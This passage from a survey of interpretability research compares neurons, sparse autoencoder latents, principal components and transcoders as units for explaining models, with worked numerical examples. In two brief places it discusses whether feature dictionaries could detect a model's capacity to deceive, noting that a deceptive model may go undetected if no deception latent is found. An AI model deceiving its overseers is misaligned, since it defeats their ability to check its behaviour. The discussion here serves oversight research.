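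*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently reached similar conclusions. Training its dictionaries took far less computation than training the original models, and their latents scored better on automatic explanation than those from comparable methods.

It was still unclear whether this would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Many of the latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images of it, although the dictionaries were trained on text alone. They also responded to both concrete examples and abstract discussion of a concept.

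The best-known latent was for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues held it at a high value, the model's output was only about the bridge and even identified the model as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because visible effects usually require activations well above the latent's normal range, and such steering often makes a model produce nonsense (Grindrod 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*).

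### One activation as a sum

A dictionary rebuilds each activation vector by adding up the directions of a few active latents. Grindrod works through an example from the 4,096-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, using the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes himself growing grim about the mouth. Only four latents contribute noticeably:

| What the latent responds to | Activation, as a share of that latent's maximum |
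|---|---|
| forms of "grow" | 45% |
| words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs to do with the body | 8% |

Adding the percentages wouldn't be meaningful, since each compares a latent with its own maximum. Together, the four latents still describe the word's role in the sentence fairly well. The automatic label for the last one refers to physical force, which doesn't fit, but Grindrod found that its strongest examples included phrases such as "his knees flexed", in which a verb goes with a body part. That pattern does fit "growing grim about the mouth".

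Grindrod chose an unusually clean case, and most words activate more latents, some of them hard to interpret. He also objects to inferring that latents are the parts of a word's meaning because they can rebuild its activation. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable. A collection of them could rebuild every word, but no column would be part of any word's meaning.

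The objection is right that reconstruction alone proves little. Experiments that remove or amplify a latent are better evidence because they test its effects on the model, and a strip of paper has no such effects to test. If removing the "-ing" latent specifically hurts predictions that depend on the "-ing" form, the latent is more than a convenient way of dividing the vector. Grindrod is also mainly criticizing a theory of word meaning, so a latent that isn't a component of what "growing" means can still be a useful component of how the model processes the word.

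### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, take a middle position. They agree that concepts are spread over neurons, but they build each feature from a limited group of neurons that activate together. They record MLP activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

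A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z lists the weights of the neurons in one group. To keep the groups small, the method sets all but the largest weights in each column to zero. Y contains no negative numbers and records how much each group contributes to each token, so it shows directly which tokens are behind each group.

Shafran and colleagues' best example is the days of the week. In GPT-2, the groups of neurons for the seven days share a core, and each day also has some neurons of its own. They gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified the shared neurons. The scores for all seven days as the next word rose by 4.7 to 6.0. When they amplified only the neurons exclusive to Sunday, the score for "Sunday" rose by 2.6 and the scores for the other days fell. The pattern isn't perfect, since amplifying Thursday's neurons also slightly raised the score for "Wednesday".

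A reader would not see the structure from a label for any single one of these neurons, and would see it in a list of seven separate directions only by noticing that the directions overlap.

In tests on two larger models, the groups steered the output towards a concept better than sparse autoencoders did and were about as good at detecting concepts. Another language model did most of the judging, though its ratings agreed well with human ones on a small sample. The main limitation is that Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 features at a time, while the case for superposition starts from models that need many thousands. These results don't show whether the groups would remain as clear at that scale.

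### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons are the main evidence that researchers cite for superposition, but they can arise in other ways. The simplest is that features don't line up with individual neurons. The earlier three-neuron layer had enough dimensions to represent baseball, vehicle and grass separately, yet every neuron took part in two features. A network can also mix quantities in one neuron because doing so helps it compute something. To multiply x by y, it can compute (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons will then respond to both x and y, although there are only two quantities to represent.

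The representation may also be nonlinear. For example, a neuron's activation might be near 1 for dogs and near 2 for horses. The two concepts share one direction, and only the size of the activation distinguishes them. An explanation that treats a larger activation as more of the same feature would get this wrong.

A network may also have no meaningful features to find. If it has memorized eight unrelated facts, it could number them from 0 to 7 in binary across three neurons. The first neuron would activate for facts 4, 5, 6 and 7, which have nothing in common except their place in the list. Mathematical constructions that do this on a large scale often need implausibly precise weights, but a network trained to memorize arbitrary data might do something similar.

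Bricken and colleagues also argue that training itself can favor polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron activates only for A, the model predicts that word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and activates for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models without superposition, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons remained polysemantic.

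The choice of unit depends on which of these possibilities holds. If features are only rotated away from the axes, a search for directions will still find them, and more easily than under superposition. But in the example with A and B, both situations produce the same activation, so no dictionary could separate them. A dictionary would also misrepresent nonlinear or memorized codes.

Elhage and colleagues reply that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations. A later layer can read a direction with one weighted sum, whereas other encodings generally take more layers to read and seem inefficient. The success of steering also suggests that networks represent a lot of information as directions, though we can't infer from it how much they represent in other ways.

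### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, and the latents depend on that size. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found three base64 latents in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They call this feature splitting.

One of the three features responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Treating digits separately made sense because the model's vocabulary joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that the next token won't be a digit.

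Bricken and colleagues therefore see splitting as a change of resolution. Related latents point in similar directions, and a larger dictionary adds detail to the summary a small one gives. Shafran and colleagues go further and suggest that splitting reflects how the model itself combines neurons, as it does for the days of the week.

Grindrod describes how a growing dictionary may replace its latents for red, blue, green, circle and square with six latents for combinations such as red circle and blue square. The new list is longer but no more informative, and it no longer shows that red circles and red squares share a color.

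The sparsity penalty encourages absorption, where a latent for a specific concept also takes on a more general property. Suppose that "woman's name" and "Lily" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the name Lily produces their sum. Two latents with activations of 1 each incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum can reconstruct it with an activation of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. So training may move the general property into the "Lily" latent, and the latent for women's names then stops activating on Lily. Anyone who used the general latent to find women's names would miss some without an obvious reason.

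One remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which divides the latents into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two together, and so on, so the early groups can't rely on specialized latents in later groups to represent general features. Grindrod reports that this reduces both problems. But when he sampled latents from the most general group of one such autoencoder, he found one for the verb "to be" and another for error handling in a particular kind of software compilation, which is not a basic concept.

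He also cites work by Leask and colleagues that found no single correct dictionary. Small dictionaries lacked useful latents that larger ones had, and some latents in the larger dictionaries could be broken down into latents from the smaller ones. That work is preliminary because it compared only two autoencoders. If it holds up, the number of features in a layer may be defined only for a chosen level of detail.

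### Whether features are all there is

The weakest claim in favor of features is that models represent many properties as directions, and the evidence for it is strong. A more ambitious claim, often called the strong feature hypothesis, is that features account for everything a model represents. Under this hypothesis, each variable in the model's computation is a direction, each direction has a meaning that people can understand by itself, and a long enough list of features would describe the whole model.

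Some of the hopes for dictionaries require a complete list of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a distant goal called enumerative safety, in which researchers use such a list to guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

There are several reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might represent one as a direction. But the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a list of the texts that activate it would look meaningless to anyone who didn't already understand the procedure. A direction may also track a real property that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see a feature for entropy respond to heat and, for no apparent reason, to the mixing of gases.

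A system's behavior can also depend on information that it doesn't represent explicitly. A chess program may choose a move because it searched through thousands of continuations. The program stores its choice, but may not store the reason in any single place. Similarly, the Arabic latent shows that the language model represents Arabic script, but not how the model recognizes it. Adding latents doesn't solve this. A dictionary with one latent for every input in its training data would reconstruct the activations very well without explaining them.

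Defenders of dictionaries can do most of their work without the strong hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description. A latent can reveal an unexpected representation or give researchers a way to change the output, even if much of the model works differently. Whether the hypothesis is true matters most when a search finds nothing. Researchers learn something about a model if they find a latent for deception and confirm its effects, but the model may still be able to deceive if they don't find one, because the dictionary may have missed the direction or no such direction may exist.

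## Which units people can understand

Even an incomplete dictionary would be useful if its entries were easier to understand than neurons. Researchers have tested this in several ways, but "understand" means something different in each test. People may have to see what a set of pictures has in common or name the concept, or a person or language model may have to predict when the unit will activate. A unit can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly may obviously belong together even though nobody can say what they share. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but that neuron did not activate on "Thursday".

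### Seeing a common pattern

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three online experiments. The right side of each screen showed nine pictures that strongly activated a unit, and the left side showed nine that barely activated it. Participants had to pick which of two more pictures, shown in the middle, belonged with those on the right. Someone who saw no pattern would choose correctly half the time.

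Colin and colleagues took 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over many layers, and found a partner direction for every neuron. They collected the 300 pictures that activate the neuron most and recorded the whole layer's activations on them. They split these activations into ten directions using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative numbers in the weights or the directions. The partner is the direction that was most often the strongest on those 300 pictures. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, its nine pictures may be a mixture, while the partner direction's pictures might show only cats.

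Each participant saw only neurons or only directions, and completed 40 trials after a practice session. About 130 people per experiment passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

| Experiment | Correct, neurons | Correct, directions |
|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: ResNet50, controlling for category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: VGG16, controlling for category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

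All three differences are statistically significant, though the evidence is weakest for VGG16 (p = 0.01). They are larger than they look, because guessing alone gives 50 percent correct answers. If we assume that people either see the pattern or guess, they saw it in about 70 percent of trials with directions and 52 percent with neurons in the second experiment.

The second and third experiments control for a shortcut. If the pictures on the left are all monkeys and one of the two middle pictures is a monkey, a participant can choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. So Colin and colleagues looked for weakly activating pictures from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, and put those on the left instead. They inspected the resulting trials and judged that this had only partly worked. Still, the advantage of directions on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9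 points, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain it.

The advantage of directions over neurons depends on the layer. In both networks, people did better with directions from deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between depth and accuracy). The correlations for neurons were weaker (0.09 and 0.24), and neither was significant after a correction for multiple tests. The reason may be that deeper layers represent more complicated properties that single neurons don't capture, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

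Colin and colleagues also checked how much the classifier uses each unit. They estimated this by multiplying the unit's activation by how sensitive the classifier's score for a picture is to a small change in the unit. Directions and their partner neurons mattered about equally in ResNet50, and directions mattered slightly more in VGG16. So the directions, on which people did better, were not just tidy patterns that the classifier ignores. Colin and colleagues did not test whether people's advantage on directions is larger for units that the classifier relies on more.

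The choice of unit changed which network looked easier to understand. With directions, people did significantly better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, because ResNet50's directions are spread over more neurons. They measure this with a score that is 1 for a direction lying on a single neuron and 0 for one weighted equally across the whole layer. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 averaged 0.45. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, these scores would correspond to directions with equal weights on about 380 and 330 neurons, respectively. The difference is real but modest, and it could also arise without superposition if features were simply rotated away from the axes.

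### A simpler alternative to neurons

Rotation alone may be enough to make neurons harder to understand. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For example, if two neurons always output the same number, one direction that weights them equally accounts for all the variation, while each neuron accounts for half.

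Dey and colleagues want explanations to be understandable and also complete, meaning that they accurately reflect what the network does. A layer's equation is perfectly complete, for example, but few people would learn much from it. The researchers' first measure of completeness is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a set of units accounts for. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, reaching 80 percent takes 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Neurons could not have done better than principal components, since by definition no other 42 perpendicular directions account for more variation. But the size of the gap means that thousands of neurons mostly vary together, in relatively few combinations.

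The second measure is ablation. Dey and colleagues removed units one after another, starting with those that varied most, and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. Some of this is also expected, because removing a component removes more of the activation.

Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two rows of images for each unit, one in order along the unit's range and the other shuffled, and asked them to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with principal components in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Unlike Colin and colleagues' task, this one covers more than the strongest activations. But a person could pass it by noticing that the images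 gradually get darker, without being able to name a concept.

Principal components can't undo superposition, because a layer never has more of them than it has dimensions. In the earlier two-dimensional layer for dog, bus and piano, activations vary equally in every direction if the three are equally common, so the method wouldn't single out the "dog" direction. Principal components were still easier to understand than AlexNet's neurons, which suggests that a good part of the problem in that network is just that neurons vary together.

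This doesn't contradict Network Dissection, whose rotation test compared AlexNet's neurons only with random directions.

### Predicting when a unit activates

Language models have too many units for people to judge, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. The simulation score of Bills and colleagues requires a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a replacement that takes less compute. The explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 short texts in which the unit activates and writes an explanation. A scoring model then uses the explanation to answer yes-or-no questions.

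In the version called detection, the scoring model must identify which texts activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model must judge whether they are the right ones. The two methods catch different mistakes. For example, if a latent activates on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the explanation "the word 'bank'" will do well on fuzzing because it points to the right token. It will do worse on detection if the test includes texts about financial banks. Without those texts, the explanation may still get a high score, and the paper acknowledges that the choice of non-activating texts needs more work.

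The main comparisons used 100 activating texts per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 texts in which it did not activate. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, and larger dictionaries scored higher than smaller ones. Neurons scored higher when the researchers counted only the most active ones on each token, but still well below latents. The scores agree reasonably well with human judgment. Across 81 explanations that people rated, the correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

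This is good evidence that latents are easier to predict than neurons, but yes-or-no questions about whether a unit activates suit latents especially well. A latent is exactly zero on most tokens, so whether it activates is most of what there is to know about it. Many neurons output a positive or negative number on nearly every token, so a yes-or-no question leaves out more about them. The question is still fair if the goal is short explanations, because a unit that is slightly active on everything is hard to describe briefly, whatever the test.

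A low score may also reflect a poor explanation rather than a confusing unit. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose competing explanations, test them on new prompts and revise them. The resulting explanations were better than those written in one attempt, both for features of Google's Gemma 2 models and for neurons of transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. Free-text explanations are also often vague and inconsistent, so *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with descriptions in a small structured language. These descriptions were as accurate as free text and more concise, and in user studies they helped people form an accurate idea of what a feature responds to.

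Some latents have a simple effect on the model's output, but their activations are hard to predict. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. No simple description covers the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. In general, latents with low fuzzing scores had effects that were slightly easier to explain. Ranking units by how well people can predict their activations would undervalue this latent.

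### The interpretability illusion

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a pattern in the examples reflects what the unit responds to in general. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this assumption can fail. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have had a confident explanation of the neuron that did not fit the others.

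To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, 82 percent of the sets from random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The patterns usually changed from one collection to another, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

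The top sentences along a random direction do have something in common, but it may have little to do with the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so they form clusters, and moving far enough in almost any direction leads to one of them. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each dataset. People can then mistake a property of the cluster for the meaning of the direction. Differences between annotators added to the problem, since some were much quicker to see patterns than others.

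BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often common words appeared in sentences as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection of texts, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9 percent showed a steady trend across all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the apparent trends were specific to one kind of text.

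This result is weaker evidence against neurons than it may seem. The "neurons" in the study are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs, not neurons inside an MLP, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions. The warning about top examples also applies to latents and to pictures. Colin and colleagues took all their pictures from one data set, ImageNet, and did not include random directions for comparison, so their participants may have recognized some patterns that come from how the network groups ImageNet's pictures.

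### Strong activations and chosen directions

Judging units only by their strongest activations probably favors neurons over sparse latents. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on baseballs and weakly on lawns, buses and twenty other things. Its top pictures will all show baseballs, so it will look like a baseball detector. Sparse latents have less of this weak activity for the top pictures to miss. Consistent with this, researchers reported in 2026 that neurons matched the features of transcoders (sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input) at their top activations but not across the full range. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the annotator who preferred latents to neurons also saw examples from the whole range, but Colin and colleagues point out that this was one person rating 162 units.

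Latents have this problem too. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, explanations based on a latent's top examples were concise and specific, but much less accurate on texts that activated it weakly. Explanations based on the full range of activations covered more of those texts but were sometimes too broad to be informative. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that a high activation threshold can also make units look impossible to interpret when they have clear meanings at lower activations.

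Selection may favor directions over neurons, because a researcher can learn many directions and keep the best but has to take the neurons that training produced. If Colin and colleagues had kept whichever of the ten directions had the most coherent pictures, their result would have been close to circular. To avoid this, they chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They decided against choosing the one that mattered most to the classifier's answers, since they hadn't chosen the neurons that way. A random choice would have put directions at a disadvantage, because some of the ten probably capture only noise.

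Colin and colleagues' rule is reasonable, but it leaves nine directions per neuron that nobody judged. They also learned each set of ten from pictures that already activated one neuron, rather than learning one dictionary for the whole layer. The experiments therefore give good evidence that, for a neuron with a confusing set of pictures, one can often find a related direction with a clearer set. They give weaker evidence about how understandable a typical entry would be in a dictionary of the whole layer, which the researchers leave to future work.

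## Which units carry the model's computation

People can understand a unit's description and still not know how the unit affects the model's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore looks for a latent's effect in the weights. Liu and Deng multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token, which gives a list of words the latent should promote. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the list includes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest".

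Liu and Deng tested such predictions by setting latents to zero. Removing a latent with a coherent word list changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable latent without one in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. So some latents have effects that researchers can predict. On average, though, only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries had a coherent list, and that share depends on the cut-offs they chose. Other latents may have effects that no word list would show, such as influencing attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

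### Faithfulness and completeness

Most behaviors depend on many units at once. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of units that together produce a behavior, and they test a proposed circuit by disabling the other units.

The usual method is mean ablation. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones, and the data set contains equal numbers of both. Mean ablation fixes the neuron's output at its average, 2, in every sentence. The output then carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but later layers still receive a value close to the neuron's normal output.

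Arora and colleagues judge a circuit by two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behavior, averaged over a set of test sentences. M is the intact model, C is the model with only the circuit working, R is the model with only the rest working, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate units ablated.

Suppose the behavior is to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". For the intact model m is 4, and with every candidate unit ablated it is 0.5. If m is 3.65 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.9. If m is 0.85 with only the candidate units outside the circuit working, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness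 score is better, despite the name.

Both scores are necessary because a model may have backups. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one group has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that group leaves the other working, so completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing the second group.

Researchers ablate only the candidate units. When those are MLP neurons, attention keeps running, so even a perfect circuit of neurons omits part of the model's mechanism for the task.

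### A circuit for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with latents on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, the simplest of which is "The parents". Others put more words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They paired each sentence with one whose subject has the opposite number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each template, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it.

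Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's contribution. They started with integrated gradients, a standard method that moves a neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents" and measures at each step how steeply m changes with the activation. The neuron's estimated contribution is the average slope times the total change in activation. They built circuits of different sizes from the neurons with the largest contributions and computed both scores for each circuit.

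Arora and colleagues found that, at comparable scores, circuits of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, which come after the second matrix has mixed the activations. They attribute the difference to the privileged basis inside the MLP. The result also supports their suspicion that earlier studies made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place.

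Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with another way of estimating contributions, called RelP. For each sentence, RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so one backward pass through the network is enough to estimate the contributions. It also corrects a double count that arises because each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the layer's input. If those numbers are 2x and 3x, the neuron outputs 6x², which is 6 when x is 1. The slope there is 12, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 12, twice the neuron's output. RelP halves the slope, so its estimate matches the output of 6.

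With RelP, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it is used at two positions in a sentence. The comparison was fair to the latents, because their circuits could also include the dictionary's error term. Experiments with Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results, and larger dictionaries did not make the latent circuits much smaller.

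This is strong evidence that neurons can be a compact basis for explaining a behavior. But verb agreement is an easy case, because the sentences are short and built from templates, and there are only two possible answers. A list of 200 neurons also doesn't explain how the neurons work together. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

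### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for their questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had already studied this task in another model with cross-layer transcoders, a kind of learned dictionary whose latents can write to several layers. They found groups of latents for the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

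RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions, generated earlier by Choi and colleagues. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched the groups of latents in the other model: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group.

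These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer in the way the explanation predicts. They are weaker evidence that the explanation covers the whole computation, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions and left 234 others out of the groups. Even some of the chosen neurons have roles that are clear only from the circuit. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

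### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations at one point in the model, but a circuit has to show how activations at one point lead to activations at the next. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders as a better fit for this purpose. A transcoder's encoder reads the input of an MLP, and its decoder predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents. Researchers can put a transcoder in place of every MLP to build a replacement model, in which all the MLP computation passes through sparse latents. The transcoder only approximates the MLP, so they also record the error:

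e(x) = MLP(x) − T(x)

where T(x) is the transcoder's output. The error appears in the circuit as a separate node, and nobody knows what it means.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder latents are near copies of single MLP neurons. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder may have 25 times as many latents as the MLP has neurons, so it could describe the layer in completely different terms.

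Their comparison treats each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. As in Llama, each neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input. A strongly positive activation usually means both sums are large and positive, and a strongly negative one means they have opposite signs, so positive and negative activations come from different inputs. Each unit therefore has its own reading direction, which shows what input it responds to, and its own writing direction, which it adds to the output.

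Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder matches a unit's reading direction and its decoder matches the same unit's writing direction. A match means a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost perpendicular.

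Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but activate often. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 9 percent of one dictionary and 64 percent of its activations. The table shows their average share of activations in six of the 13 transcoders, with the threshold at 0.7.

| Model | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 22% | 53% |
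| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski write that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers. Going by the table's averages, this is true of seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is higher at particular layers and with the looser threshold, and it reaches 83 percent in Gemma 3 27B. In two of the 13, neuron features are less common in the second half of the layers than in the first. Overall, though, they are clearly more common in later layers, and the same pattern appears in circuits. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the circuit latents for all but one of the transcoders tested this way. They never made up more than 33 percent in the first third.

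One possible reason for the difference is that neurons in early layers are more polysemantic, so copying them helps a transcoder less. Another is how researchers train the transcoders, which strongly affects the share in early layers.

### Different runs, different latents

If a dictionary finds the model's own units, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a small language model, Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

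Two runs may learn the same latents in a different order, so the researchers paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other. An algorithm chose the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. In a larger dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

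A latent can be easy to understand and still not appear in another run. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activations well. The latent matched with it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, however, latents shared by more runs had better descriptions.

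The amount of overlap depends on the method. Older autoencoders that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more often than Top-K ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent overlap. Overlap also rises with longer training and falls with dictionary size. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents settle. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 29 percent of its latents matched. With 5 million tokens, the predictions were only modestly worse, but just 2 percent of the latents matched.

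Two dictionaries with different latents may still contain much of the same information, as a layer does when its axes are rotated. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents from different runs lay in the same small regions of the activation space. If this is generally true, the group of directions is a property of the model, while the individual latents are partly a product of the training run.

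Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether the stable latents are the ones that copy neurons. They trained pairs of Top-K transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million latents, 32 times as many, the number that recurred only about doubled, to 22,000. That is not many more than the 20,480 units they get by splitting the layer's neurons by sign. Just under half of the 22,000 were neuron features.

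The encoders of the remaining latents often stayed close to their random starting directions. The median cosine similarity was 0.48, compared with about 0 for unrelated directions. This suggests that the starting weights partly shape these latents.

JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero, gave a different result. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, and only 13,000 latents were neuron features. So at least 54,000 stable latents did not match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have not explained these latents. This is a serious gap, because their general conclusion is that neuron features are most of what transcoders learn reliably. That conclusion is well supported for their smaller Top-K transcoders, but the JumpReLU result contradicts it.

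### Matching the layer and matching the predictions

A replacement for an MLP can succeed in two ways. It can reproduce the layer's output, or it can preserve the model's predictions. Researchers measure the first by the share of the output's variation that the replacement fails to explain, which is 0 for a perfect copy. They measure the second by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities for the next token, p, and the replacement's, q:

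KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. Suppose the original model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8 and "Houston" 0.2, and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Identical predictions would give 0.

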